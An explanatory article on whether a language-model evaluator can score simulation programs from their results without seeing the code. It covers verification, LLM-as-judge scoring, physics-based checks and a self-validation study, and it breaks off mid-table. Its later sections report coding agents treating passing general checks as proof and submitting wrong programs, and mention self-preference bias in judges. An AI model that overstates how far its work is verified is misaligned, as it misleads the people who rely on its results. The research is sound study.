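# Can a language model judge a simulation from its results alone? Evaluator models that score simplified numerical outputs without seeing the code

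## What is being judged, and what does the evaluator see?

A simulation model is a program that computes how a system behaves over time. Engineers use such programs to predict how a crane, a vehicle or a robot arm will move before anyone builds it. Language models can now write simulation models from a description in words, but someone or something must then check them. One proposed method is a second call to a language model, which reads the description and a short table of the program's results and scores the program without seeing the code.

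A mass on a spring is enough to show what this involves. Suppose the description consists of two sentences:

> A mass of 2 kg slides without friction on a level table, and a spring of stiffness 50 N/m connects it to a wall. At time zero the mass is at rest and the spring is stretched by 0.1 m. Compute the mass's displacement from the spring's relaxed position over 1 s.

Seven lines of Python will do the job:

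```python
m, k = 2.0, 50.0              # mass, stiffness
x, v, dt = 0.1, 0.0, 0.0001   # displacement, velocity, time step
for n in range(10001):
    if n % 2500 == 0:
        print(n * dt, round(x, 3))
    v = v - (k / m) * x * dt
    x = x + v * dt
```

The spring pulls the mass back with a force proportional to the displacement. The loop turns that force into a change of velocity and the velocity into a change of position, ten thousand times over. It prints every 2,500th position, rounded to the millimetre:

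| Time (s) | Displacement (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.032 |
| 0.50 | −0.080 |
| 0.75 | −0.082 |
| 1.00 | 0.028 |

In this case, a reader who has the two sentences and the table, but not the seven lines of code, can get a long way toward judging whether the program is right. A textbook formula gives the displacement as 0.1 · cos(5t), where 5 is the square root of stiffness divided by mass, and it reproduces all five rows. If someone had typed in a mass of 4 kg by mistake, the displacement at 0.25 s would be 0.063 instead of 0.032. Many systems of practical interest have no such formula, so the reader needs some other idea of what the numbers should look like.

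The problem statement is the description, the generator is the language model that writes the program, and the evaluator is the model call that scores the program. The same language model can be both generator and evaluator. Möltner, Manzl, Pieber and Gerstmayr built and tested a scheme of this kind on mechanical multibody systems in *Creation, Evaluation and Self-Validation of Simulation Models with Large Language Models* (2025). *Perception Before Simulation* (Möltner, Manzl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, explains that a multibody simulation model describes bodies, the joints, springs and constraints between them, and the forces on them. The solver, the part of the software that does the numerical work, assembles the equations of motion from the model. Whoever writes such a model therefore rarely writes an equation, and typical mistakes are a missing part, a wrong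 connection or a wrong number.

### Verification, validation and agreement with a problem statement

Engineers use two kinds of checks to decide whether a simulation is right. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) defines both on its page *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*. Verification is checking that the computational model fits the mathematical description, and validation is checking that it accurately represents the real-world application. More loosely, verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether they are the right equations for the purpose.

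A 2006 ASME standard, quoted in SimTK's glossary entry *Verification*, divides verification into two parts. Code verification looks for mistakes in how the software carries out its numerical methods, and calculation verification checks how accurate a particular calculation is. The spring program can fail on accuracy even when its mass, stiffness and equations are correct. With a time step of 0.01 s instead of 0.0001 s, the row at 0.25 s comes out as 0.029 instead of 0.032.

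Validation needs evidence from outside the computer. A real table has friction, so the mass swings a little less far each time, and only a measurement can show whether the difference matters. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) calls for quantitative assessment at enough points, and for a comparison between the conditions those points cover and the conditions the model is intended for. In the automotive industry, prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a white paper by Bosch, ZF and UNITY, likewise has engineers validate models against "appropriate comparative data".

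The evaluator tests whether the program's results agree with the problem statement. If the generator typed a stiffness of 5 N/m instead of 50, the program may solve its own equations perfectly but simulate a different system from the one in the text. This error can be identified without asking whether frictionless motion describes any real table well. Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series*, write that credibility requires a model adequate for its purpose and an implementation aligned with its specification. Agreement with a problem statement falls under the second requirement. Testing it is closer to verification than to validation, but verification in ASME's sense starts from a mathematical description, whereas the evaluator starts from prose and must translate it into mechanics on its own.

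"Self-validation" is therefore a looser term than "validation" in engineering, because the evaluator checks results against the problem statement and not against measurements. If the problem statement leaves out friction by mistake, even a perfect evaluator will accept a frictionless program. The check also doesn't separate errors that engineers treat as distinct. For example, an evaluator that finds 0.029 in the row at 0.25 s cannot tell from that row whether the time step was too long or the spring was slightly too stiff.

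### Why a run without errors is not enough

The easiest way to test a machine-written program is to run it. Python stops with an error message if the code calls a function that does not exist, and a solver may fail if the constraints contradict each other, but a wrong stiffness value causes neither failure. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) compares output trajectories with a reference simulation because small errors in how parameters map onto the software can leave code that compiles but simulates the wrong thing. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) likewise record separately whether the solver finishes and whether its solution matches an expert's.

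A program can finish and produce plausible output with wrong numbers. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) calls this a silent failure. In the study, language models wrote scripts to compute the water balance of six river basins from the output of an Earth system model. These scripts analyse a simulation's output rather than run a simulation, but they go wrong in the same way. One script by GPT-5 ran to the end and drew a polished figure. It used the right variable for the area of each grid cell but left out the fraction of the cell that is land. Coastal cells therefore counted with their full area, sea included, which pulled the basin averages towards zero. The averages were still within 1–2 % of the reference values, and the researchers judge that the figure would pass visual review by anyone without those values.

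Another script for the same task, written by Claude Haiku, made an error in clipping the data to the basins' outlines and gave five of the six basins identical values for rainfall, evaporation and runoff. A hydrologist would reject the figure at once, because the Amazon basin cannot have the same rainfall as the Orange River basin in southern Africa. Zhou and colleagues call this an obvious failure, and an evaluator that sees only results may be able to catch such failures without further help. To catch a silent failure, it needs its own fairly exact estimate of what the results should be.

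Coding tools commonly attempt automatic repair by returning the error message to the language model and asking for a corrected version. This works only when there is an error message. A program with a wrong mass produces none, so the repair loop ends as if the program were correct. Catching the mistake requires a separate check of the program's output.

### Language models as judges, and what they get to see

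Researchers call a large language model (LLM) that grades another system's output an "LLM-as-judge". The judge receives a prompt with the item to grade, the criteria and the answer format, and it returns a score or a preference between two items. *SimulBench* (2024), a benchmark of creative simulation tasks that language models act out in text, is a typical example. It had GPT-4 assign scores from 1 to 10, each with a definition, because this is cheaper and easier to repeat than hiring human annotators. Because the order of two responses can affect the judge's choice, it compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the judge chose the same response both times.

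Scoring one simulation model at a time avoids that bias, but self-preference bias may remain. This is a judge's tendency to give higher scores to code from its own model family. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a known concern, and it is an obvious one when the same language model is both generator and evaluator.

How much a judge can find out depends heavily on its prompt. Code is the most direct evidence. In *Reversed Model Verification by Inferring Conceptual Models from Simulation Code*, Neykova and Groen have a language model read the code of an agent-based simulation and infer its conceptual model, which describes what the simulation contains and how its parts behave. A person can then compare that description with what they intended. A judge can also receive the raw results (10,001 displacements for the spring) or simplified results, such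 as the five rounded rows above.

An evaluator can also work from plots. AutoCred, the system of Shrikant and colleagues, takes a textual description and time series from several runs, and has a language model write scripts that draw diagnostic plots. It then bases its scores on what the language model observes in the plots. Like the evaluator that reads a table, it never reads the simulation's code.

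A reference solution makes the task far easier and often removes the need for a judge. If an expert has already built a simulation model of the same problem, an ordinary program can check whether the two sets of numbers differ by less than a tolerance. Self-validation is meant for cases where no reference solution exists.

Some judges see several kinds of evidence at once. In *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for models in the graphical simulation tool Simulink, human experts saw the task specification, the delivered model and its outputs together. Their five-point scale reserved the middle score for borderline cases and cases with too little evidence to decide. An evaluator that sees only five rows of numbers will have too little evidence more often than an expert who sees the whole model.

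### Reasons for withholding the code, and the price

One reason to leave out the code and simplify the results is to keep the prompt short. In *A Guide to Large Language Models in Modeling and Simulation*, Giabbanelli (2026) warns that a large volume of simulation data can be excessive because language models cannot attend to everything, but also that naive simplification can lose information.

A table of positions also looks the same whether the program was written in Python, Modelica or Simulink, so one evaluator prompt can serve them all. Even within one language, correct programs differ. Gerstmayr and colleagues point out that a model of a mass with a spring and a damper can use one combined spring-damper or two separate elements, with identical mechanics. Only an evaluator that reads the code has to work out that this difference is harmless.

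Hiding the code makes the evaluator only partly independent of the generator. Code carries traces of the generator's reasoning, such as variable names, comments, or a confident remark that the units are consistent, and an evaluator that reads them may repeat the generator's mistake. The numerical results don't contain these traces, but both models still work from the same problem statement. If "beyond the relaxed position" has two readings and the generator picks the wrong one, an evaluator built on the same language model may well pick it too, and the table will then look right to it.

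The scheme resembles what engineers do. Shrikant and colleagues describe analysts who inspect diagnostic plots, examine modelling assumptions and compare observed patterns with expected behaviour. The evaluator can make such comparisons, but it cannot examine assumptions that appear only in the code. According to prostep ivip, a simulation's credibility depends partly on the transparency of its assumptions and the traceability of its results.

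Another drawback of hiding the code is that different programs can produce the same table. In free fall without air resistance, for example, a wrong mass leaves the trajectory unchanged. Möltner and colleagues mention this case in their sketch paper as a reason to check parameters as well as motion. And even when the evaluator finds a row that looks wrong, it can't identify the line of code that caused it.

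### The four outcomes of a verdict

A score becomes a verdict once someone sets a threshold above which a simulation model passes. To find out how good the verdicts are, researchers need problems with known answers. An expert writes a simulation model of each problem, the ground-truth model, and it settles which machine-written models are correct. The evaluator never sees it. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells, and the letters stand for the number of cases in each:

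| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation model is correct | correct acceptance (A) | false alarm (B) |
| Simulation model is wrong | false acceptance (C) | correct rejection (D) |

A false alarm can lead someone to discard a correct program or waste an expert's time rechecking it. A false acceptance gives wrong numbers to people who rely on them, and the harm depends on what they use the numbers to decide. A stricter threshold generally reduces false acceptances but increases false alarms.

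Precision and recall describe the two errors as rates. Both require a choice of which class to call positive, that is, which one the evaluator is supposed to find. If "correct" is positive, precision is the share of accepted simulation models that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct simulation models that the evaluator accepts:

precision = A / (A + C)

recall = A / (A + B)

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

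F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2A / (2A + B + C)

If "wrong" is the positive class, precision is the share of rejected simulation models that are wrong, D / (D + B). Recall is the share of wrong simulation models that the evaluator rejects, D / (D + C), and the F-score becomes 2D / (2D + B + C).

The F-score can change greatly depending on which class counts as positive. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 simulation models, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and accepts 76 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its F-score is 0.92 if "correct" is the positive class but 0.59 if "wrong" is, because it missed half of the wrong models. An evaluator that accepted all 100 without reading anything would score 0.89 with "correct" as the positive class and zero with "wrong".

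## How was the scheme built and tested, and what did it find?

In *Creation, Evaluation and Self-Validation of Simulation Models with Large Language Models*, most of the language models identified more than half of the wrong simulation models, and the best one distinguished correct from wrong models with high accuracy. The four authors, all from the University of Innsbruck, had developed parts of the scheme in earlier work.

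### Two forerunners

In *Multibody Models Generated from Natural Language*, Gerstmayr, Manzl and Pieber (2024) explored how well language models could write multibody models from descriptions in ordinary language. They gave several language models a set of test problems that required code for Exudyn, a multibody simulation package with a Python interface, and published the full responses. They mainly used proprietary models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because small language models could not yet handle complicated modelling and coding.

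An expert can check a modest number of such programs by reading them, but not thousands. *Virtual Labs with Large Language Models and Multibody Simulation* (Möltner, Pieber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build a large collection automatically. A language model writes a simulation model and a series of conjectures about the system, for example that a slider moves along a line. AI agents then run the simulation and use its output to accept or reject each conjecture. If many conjectures are accepted, the researchers assume that both the conjectures and the simulation model are correct, so the simulation model is added to a knowledge base. In first tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could write simulation code relevant to accepting or rejecting conjectures.

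That assumption is safer when the conjectures are more demanding. In a slider-crank mechanism, a connecting rod links a rotating crank to a slider, which moves back and forth. A conjecture that the slider moves in a straight line holds for any crank length, so a program with the wrong length would pass. If the slider's path runs through the crank's axis, its stroke is twice the crank's length, and testing for this would catch the mistake. That test would still miss a wrong mass, or a misreading of the description that affected both the conjecture and the program.

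The self-validation study still judged programs by their output. Every problem came with an expert's solution, so the study could also measure how often the judgement was right. The language models used what the abstract calls "a predefined set of validation methods", whereas in the earlier proposal they generated conjectures for each system.

### Problem statements with random values

The study used parameterised problems because a language model may solve a problem with one fixed set of numbers by luck, or because the problem was in its training data. In the group's later work, each problem is a template, a fixed text with gaps for values such as mass, gravity, dimensions and stiffness, which a program fills at random. Gerstmayr and colleagues typically insert 5 to 10 values per problem in MecEng, a 2026 benchmark that extends the study's pipeline. The expert's program receives the same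 values as the text, so the expert only has to solve the problem once to have a correct solution for every variant.

One of the simplest problem statements appears in the sketch paper by Möltner and colleagues. A point mass of 10 kg starts at the origin with a horizontal velocity of 5 m/s and an upward velocity of 1 m/s. The only force on it is gravity, with an acceleration of 9.81 m/s², and the program has to compute its motion for 1 s. The statement also specifies that the mass can fall below its starting height because the model leaves out contact with the ground. The generator therefore has little to guess, and an evaluator that reads the same text has the information it needs to work out the motion.

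The sketch paper's 23 templates range from this simple flying mass point through oscillators and pendulums to a four-bar mechanism, a bridge made of springs, and beams. Some templates vary the number of bodies as well as the values, so one variant may have a longer chain of pendulums than another. MecEng has 84 templates, which Gerstmayr and colleagues describe as more than double the earlier set, so the study must have had fewer than 42.

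Using random values also lets researchers check how much a result depends on the values drawn. Möltner and colleagues ran their 23 templates with five sets of values each, 115 tasks in all, and then repeated the experiment with ten sets. The average success of each method they compared changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Results for individual language models changed more, and the researchers treat models less than about 5 points apart as indistinguishable.

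### From problem statement to running program

Language models have seen a lot of Python in training but much less of Exudyn. One remedy is to train a model further on the simulation software's own code, as another group did for the multibody program PyChrono. The Innsbruck group used models without further training and supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt.

The generator writes the program in two steps, a procedure the sketch paper adopts from the study. It first receives the problem statement and a list of available components, and selects the ones it needs. The list in the sketch paper has 27 entries, including ground, point masses, rigid bodies, spring-dampers, joints and beams. The generator then receives the problem statement again, along with the syntax and usage of the selected components, and writes the program.

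The selection step keeps the prompt short. In MecEng, instructions for all 25 components available at the middle level of difficulty would take up about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but even the most complicated problems at that level need no more than six components. A generator that omits an essential component never gets the instructions for it, so the mistake is hard to repair, and Gerstmayr and colleagues found that the program then mostly fails. Including a superfluous component does little harm, and they do not count it as an error.

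For the flying mass point, the program amounts to very little. With Exudyn's syntax replaced by plain words, it looks like this:

```text
add a point mass:  mass 10, position (0, 0, 0),
                   velocity (5, 1, 0), gravity (0, -9.81, 0)
assemble the system
solve from 0 s to 1 s
```

In Exudyn, a body is an "object" attached to a "node", which holds its coordinates. "Markers" define the points where joints, springs and forces act on a body, and "sensors" record quantities during the run. Once the assembly command completes the model, the solver can compute the motion.

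Möltner and colleagues have the language model write code for a simulation tool rather than compute the motion itself, because language models can fail at seemingly simple arithmetic. The evaluator is still exposed to such errors. With only text to work with, it must do the arithmetic itself to check whether a displacement of −3.905 m after 1 s is right.

Language models now rarely make syntax errors in Python. Of the 5,635 programs they wrote for the sketch paper's standard tasks, two contained such errors. Programs still crash for other reasons, for instance when the generator invents an argument that an Exudyn function does not accept. The MecEng pipeline runs each program in a separate process with a time limit, because some contain endless loops or create far too many bodies.

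Both 2026 papers also replace the generator's solver settings with those from the expert's program. With identical settings, a difference between the two solutions points to the simulation model rather than to a time step that was too long. However, such a benchmark does not test whether a language model can choose a suitable time step.

### When does a program count as wrong?

To grade the evaluator, the researchers first had to decide which simulation models were wrong. The abstract names two criteria, executability and correctness. For correctness, the sketch paper uses the study's tolerance of 0.1 and applies it to the norm of the difference between the generated solution and the expert's. A program subtracts one solution from the other at every output time and for every coordinate, including velocities. It then squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The solutions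 agree if the result is below 0.1.

The flying mass point shows how this rule treats different mistakes. The norms below assume 100 output times and include positions and velocities:

| Mistake in the program | Position after 1 s (m) | Norm of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| none | (5.000, −3.905) | 0 |
| gravity 9.80 instead of 9.81 m/s² | (5.000, −3.900) | 0.06 |
| gravity 9.18 instead of 9.81 m/s² | (5.000, −3.590) | 3.9 |
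| the two velocities swapped | (1.000, 0.095) | 65 |
| gravity acting upward | (5.000, 5.905) | 122 |
| mass 1 kg instead of 10 kg | (5.000, −3.905) | 0 |

Most mistakes exceed the tolerance by a wide margin, but rounding gravity to 9.80 stays within it, so the rule counts that program as correct. An evaluator that sees three decimals could detect the 5 mm discrepancy and reject the program, which would be scored as a false alarm. Some leniency makes sense because, according to the study's abstract, the field often relies on accepted approximations. But the evaluator's grade then depends partly on whether its tolerance matches the researchers'.

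The rule also depends on the number of output times, because the differences accumulate. With 1,000 output times instead of 100, the norm for the rounded value of gravity rises from 0.06 to 0.20, and the same program counts as wrong. This does no harm within one problem as long as the number of output times stays fixed, but across problems the same tolerance is stricter for long simulations and for systems with many bodies.

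MecEng uses a much narrower tolerance of 0.00001. Möltner and colleagues returned to 0.1 for their sketches because the language models that read them often round coordinates, for example writing 0.866 for the sine of 60°. This rounding alone can push an otherwise correct simulation model outside the narrower tolerance.

The last row of the table, the wrong mass in free flight, is harder to deal with because the two trajectories are identical. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe the study's comparison with expert models as one "via simulation outputs". A grader that compares only outputs counts the 1 kg projectile as correct, so an evaluator that accepts it is scored as right. Both miss the same error, and the F-score cannot reveal it. The 2026 papers also compare the parameters inside the two programs, and that comparison would reject the 1 kg projectile.

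### What the evaluator had to do

The study's evaluators looked for parametrization errors, which are wrong values such as the mistyped mass in the spring example. Such errors are common. On MecEng's rigid-body problems, the eight best open-weight language models (whose trained weights anyone can download) connected the right components in 88.6 % of cases on average but reached the right numerical solution in only 77.5 %. Gerstmayr and colleagues conclude that language models get the main mechanical concepts right but often choose the detailed parameters wrongly.

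A validation method is a predefined kind of check that the evaluator applies to a simulation model. *Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026), which cites the study as work on self-validation, offers a useful way to divide such a check into parts. Wang's system is for Modelica, a language for describing physical systems with equations. It records each requirement as a statement about the physical system, the quantities to observe, the conditions under which to simulate, and a rule for judging the outcome.

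For the flying mass point, the statement could be that no horizontal force acts. The quantity to observe is then the horizontal position, and the simulation runs with the values in the problem statement. The rule is that the position must grow by 1.25 m every quarter of a second. A program with swapped velocities fails because its mass moves only 0.25 m horizontally in that time. A program with the wrong gravity passes, so the evaluator needs at least one more check that involves the vertical motion.

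In Wang's system, the language model writes its own list of requirements from the task. With a predefined set of checks, every evaluator faces the same kinds of check, so it is possible to compare language models and find out which checks work best. But a predefined set is less flexible. If none of its checks is sensitive to a parameter, even a very capable evaluator that follows them exactly will miss an error in that parameter.

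In Wang's system, the benchmark's own evaluator scores each submission and decides whether a task counts as solved, rather than the language model that did the work. The system passed 202 of 232 tasks with DeepSeek v4 Flash and the same number with Claude Sonnet 5. The other 30 may include runs that ended without a submission, so they may not all be cases where the language model wrongly accepted its own work. But separate scoring lets researchers find such cases, as did the expert solutions in the Innsbruck study.

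### How well did the evaluators do?

The study measured the evaluators' performance with F-scores. According to its abstract, most of the language models identified "a majority of incorrect models", and the best one distinguished correct simulation models from incorrect ones with high accuracy. The abstract does not report the F-scores, which class counted as positive, or the results for individual validation methods. It also omits how many digits and time points the evaluators saw and what score a simulation model needed to pass.

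The finding about most language models concerns recall on wrong simulation models, which is D / (D + C) in the notation of the four outcomes. A majority means that this share exceeds one half, so a language model could meet the description and still accept almost half of the wrong programs. Such an evaluator would save some work as a filter before an expert's review, but it would accept far too many wrong programs to be the only check before someone uses the results.

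Recall on wrong models also does not count false alarms. Suppose an evaluator receives 100 correct and 100 wrong simulation models and rejects 60% of each group at random. It catches 60 wrong models, a majority, without using the results. Its F-score with "wrong" as the positive class is 0.55. A second evaluator that catches the same 60 wrong models but rejects only 10 correct ones scores 0.71. The abstract's statement about most language models is consistent with both evaluators.

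The statement about the best language model is stronger, because an evaluator that rejects at random cannot separate the two groups well. It shows that at least one language model could often tell from the problem statement and the simulation results whether the parameters were right. How often it could do so matters in practice, but "high accuracy" could describe anything from a useful assistant to a nearly reliable test.

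Möltner and colleagues later describe the study as covering a broad range of open-weight language models and name Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the best-performing one. They chose it to write code in their sketch experiments, so they may mean that it was the best at generating simulation models. It is less clear whether it was also the best evaluator, since judging a simulation from numbers is a different task from writing one. The group found that instruction following and coding ability were related to success on its problems. An evaluator needs to follow instructions to work through a set of checks in order, but it may need coding ability less if it only reads a table.

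### What happened to the evaluator afterwards

The group's two 2026 papers use ordinary programs, not a language model, to judge the results by comparing each generated simulation model with an expert's. Gerstmayr and colleagues distinguish three ways to evaluate language models in engineering: comparison with people, scores from language models acting as judges, and automatic checks against known solutions or fixed rules. They place MecEng and their own earlier study in the last category.

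A benchmark can do without an evaluator because it has expert solutions for all its problems, so this choice does not suggest that the evaluator had failed. Möltner and colleagues still suggest adding something similar to their pipeline, which detects errors but does not correct them. Their proposed "critic agent" would check results and have the simulation model rebuilt when necessary. Unlike the study's evaluator, this agent would act on its verdict, so a false alarm could lead it to replace a correct program with a wrong one.

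Generators have since become much better at these problems. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that by 2026 the best language models solved nearly 100% of the study's problems, which was a main reason for making MecEng harder. In the sketch paper, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct produced a correct simulation model for 94.8% of the 115 tasks when given the description as text, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all 115.

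Evaluators are harder to test when generators make so few errors. A rate of 94.8 % leaves six wrong simulation models out of 115, so catching one more raises the recall on wrong models by 17 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 leaves none, so an evaluator's recall on its wrong models would be undefined. Researchers who want to repeat the study with current language models need harder problems, weaker generators or errors inserted on purpose. Inserted errors are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may differ from the ones that language models make. For instance, we would learn little about how an evaluator handles a misread angle from a script that doubles a random mass.

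The study's conditions were also favourable in some respects. If its problem statements resembled the one for the flying mass point, they were complete and precise, whereas an engineer's first description of a machine may leave out a dimension or the direction of an axis. Möltner and colleagues note that descriptions of complex systems become lengthy and error-prone, which is why they turned to sketches. Many of the systems are also textbook examples, and the training data of language models probably includes a good deal about how a pendulum or an oscillator should behave. An evaluator can use that knowledge to judge a table of displacements, but it would have less relevant knowledge about an unusual machine that no textbook describes.

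All the programs ran in Exudyn, and the choice of software affects which mistakes reach the evaluator. Exudyn assembles the equations of motion itself, so a generator has little opportunity to get a sign wrong in one. That mistake is easy to make when the generator writes the equations, as in the seven-line spring example, and a test built on parametrization errors does not measure how well an evaluator would find it.

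## What can an evaluator check the numbers against?

To judge an output, the evaluator needs some expectation of what it should be. Software testers call the source of that expectation a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the program under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding such a procedure. It is acute for simulations, because people usually run them to find values, such as displacements, that they don't already know. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, found that perfect oracles are often unavailable for scientific programs.

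A crash is an implicit oracle that testers don't have to write, since almost no specification allows a program to crash. Other oracles come from a formal specification, an earlier version of the program or known relationships between outputs. Barr and colleagues write that when none of these is adequate, testers rely on people, who bring informal expectations and knowledge of the domain. In self-validation, the evaluator takes over that role.

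An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct results, and complete if it accepts all correct results. An unsound oracle therefore produces false acceptances, and an incomplete one produces false alarms. Most checks available to an evaluator can expose only some errors.

### Formulas, starting values and resting positions

A closed-form solution, a formula that gives the result directly, is the most informative thing an evaluator can check the numbers against. For a body dropped from 10 m without air resistance, the height after 1 s is 10 − ½ · 9.81 · 1² = 5.095 m. A program with gravity mistyped as 9.18 m/s² gives 5.410 m, and one with gravity pointing upward gives 14.905 m, so the evaluator can detect either mistake from a single row. A wrong mass again leaves the result unchanged.

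The formula also has to fit the problem. The textbook period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), comes to 2.006 s for a length of 1 m, but it holds only for small swings. The same pendulum released at 60° has a period of 2.153 s. An evaluator that applied the textbook formula to that case would find the simulation 7% off and might reject a correct program.

Starting values are the easiest to check. The falling body must begin at 10 m, and the mass on the spring from the first section must begin at 0.100 m. A program that prints millimetres instead of metres fails in the first row. An evaluator can also check boundary values at the edges of a structure. For example, the clamped end of a beam must not move. But a body that starts at the right height can still fall with the wrong acceleration, so an evaluator learns almost nothing about the forces from these checks.

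If a system comes to rest, an evaluator can use static equilibrium to predict where. If the 2 kg mass hangs from the 50 N/m spring and a damper slows it down, the spring's final stretch is its load divided by its stiffness, 2 · 9.81 / 50 = 0.392 m. A stiffness of 5 N/m would give 3.924 m, and missing gravity would give zero. The damping doesn't appear in the formula, so a program with ten times too much damping also passes if the run lasts long enough. The evaluator can check forces in a similar way. If a 100 N load sits a quarter of the way along a beam on two supports, the nearer support carries 75 N and the other 25 N. This check catches a load in the wrong place but misses a wrong stiffness, because the support forces don't depend on how stiff the beam is.

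A sensible tolerance for such checks depends on the quantity being checked. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that run experiments, tests its heat-conduction simulators against exact formulas whenever the code changes. It allows an error of 0.01% in the steady temperature of a single layer, but 0.5% in the rising surface temperature of a thick plate under constant heating.

### Conservation laws, limiting cases and rough sizes

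Many problems have no usable formula, but physics still restricts the answer. The stretched spring stores ½ · 50 · 0.1² = 0.25 J at the start. Without friction, the sum of spring energy and kinetic energy must stay at 0.25 J, so the mass must pass the relaxed position at 0.5 m/s. If the total energy grows, the force probably has the wrong sign or the time integration is unstable. If the problem statement includes a damper, the energy must fall, and a program that conserves it has probably left the damper out. The evaluator can calculate the total energy only if the table contains velocities as well as positions.

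A momentum check is less decisive. Suppose a 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg cart at rest. If the carts stick together, both move at 2 m/s. If they bounce off each other without losing energy, the 2 kg cart moves at 1 m/s and the 1 kg cart at 4 m/s. The total momentum is 6 kg·m/s in both cases, so checking it cannot reveal that the generator modelled the wrong kind of collision.

A limiting case is a simpler version of the problem with a known answer. Suppose the falling body now meets air resistance that decelerates it by 0.01 times the square of its speed (in SI units). Even without the formula for this motion, an evaluator can check that the body is higher after 1 s than the 5.095 m it would reach without air resistance, because resistance can only delay the fall. The correct height is 5.173 m. A program that reverses the sign of the resistance gives 5.013 m and fails this check,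 but one that makes the resistance ten times too strong gives 5.735 m and passes, even though its error is much larger.

An order-of-magnitude estimate mainly catches unit errors. The mass on the spring should oscillate with a period of roughly a second. If the generator read 50 N/m as 50 N/mm, the period would shrink from 1.26 s to 0.04 s. A factor-of-two error in the mass or stiffness would change the period by only about 40%, too little to stand out in a rough estimate.

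### Checks that need a second run

Some checks compare two runs of the same program, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the correct output beforehand. A metamorphic relation describes how the output must change when an input changes in a known way. For the undamped spring, the period is 2π√(m/k), so quadrupling the stiffness must halve it. The displacement at 0.25 s in the new table must therefore equal the displacement at 0.50 s in the old one, which was −0.080 m.

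This relation exposes structural mistakes. Suppose the generator added a second 50 N/m spring that the problem statement doesn't mention. Quadrupling the first spring's stiffness would then raise the total from 100 to 250 N/m, and the period would shrink by a factor of only 1.58 instead of 2.

In *Validation of Dynamic Simulation Models Using Metamorphic Testing and Given-When-Then Patterns*, Sudheerbabu, Truscan and colleagues built a tool that lets engineers define such relations for simulations whose inputs and outputs vary over time. The tool runs the simulation once with the original inputs and once with each changed set. Their example is a cooling system for a ship engine's lubricating oil. One test requires the oil temperature to eventually rise above its level in the original run while staying within its limits. This is a much weaker requirement than "the period must halve", because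 any increase within the limits satisfies it.

Refining the time step is also a comparison between runs. The spring program gives these displacements at 0.25 s:

| Time step (s) | Displacement at 0.25 s (m) | Change (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 0.02915 | |
| 0.0050 | 0.03034 | 0.00119 |
| 0.0025 | 0.03094 | 0.00060 |

Each halving of the time step halves the change, as theory predicts for this simple method. If the pattern continues, the remaining changes add up to about 0.0006, so the displacement approaches 0.0315 m, which agrees with the formula. An evaluator can thus estimate the numerical error without knowing the exact solution. *SciResearch-Eval* similarly tests whether the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts for each time-stepping method. Its tests also confirm that a coarse mesh distorts the early rise in surface temperature by more than 10%.

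An evaluator that receives one table cannot make either comparison by itself. Someone has to run the program again or include the extra results in the prompt from the start.

### Which checks pin down the value?

Suppose the generator typed a mass of 4 kg instead of 2 kg in the spring program. Only some of the checks notice:

| Check | Correct program | Program with 4 kg | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
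| Displacement at 0.25 s against the formula | 0.032 m | 0.063 m | yes |
| Energy at the relaxed position, using the 2 kg in the problem statement | 0.25 J | 0.125 J | yes |
| Energy at the relaxed position, using the program's own mass | 0.25 J | 0.25 J | no |
| Starting displacement | 0.100 m | 0.100 m | no |
| Period of roughly a second | 1.26 s | 1.78 s | no |
| Period halves when stiffness quadruples | 1.26 to 0.63 s | 1.78 to 0.89 s | no |
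| Displacement at 0.25 s settles as the time step shrinks | to 0.0315 m | to 0.0634 m | no |

Both successful checks use the mass from the problem statement. The other checks test properties shared by every undamped oscillator with this starting position, or at least every one of roughly this size. The two energy checks differ only in where the mass comes from. If the program prints its own total energy and the evaluator only confirms that it stays constant, the check no longer compares the results with the problem statement.

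General checks are still useful for rejecting programs. An undamped oscillator that gains energy is wrong, whatever its mass. But many wrong programs can pass a general check, and combining several checks may not rule out many more. For example, the 4 kg program passes five checks in the table.

### How coding agents checked their own finite-element programs

Language models often treat passing such general checks as proof. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this on finite-element programs, which divide a body into small elements and compute how they deform together. *FEM-Bench* (2025), the benchmark that the study extends, lists equilibrium, symmetry, energy consistency and mesh convergence among the field's established tests.

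The researchers gave six language models 17 tasks on topics such as bending plates, metals that deform permanently and vibrating structures. The models worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code before submitting. Each model made five attempts per task in each of two agent set-ups, for a total of 1,020 attempts. Of these, 926 ended in a submission, and 249 submissions (27%) failed a comparison with reference solutions, even though the agent had done some checking of its own in every failed case.

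To find out what had gone wrong with the checking, Hamdi and colleagues had three language models classify each case and a fourth settle disagreements. One case could fall into several categories:

| Failure of self-verification | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 182 | 73.1% | An agent tested its solver only on a cube aligned with the axes; it failed on a distorted mesh |
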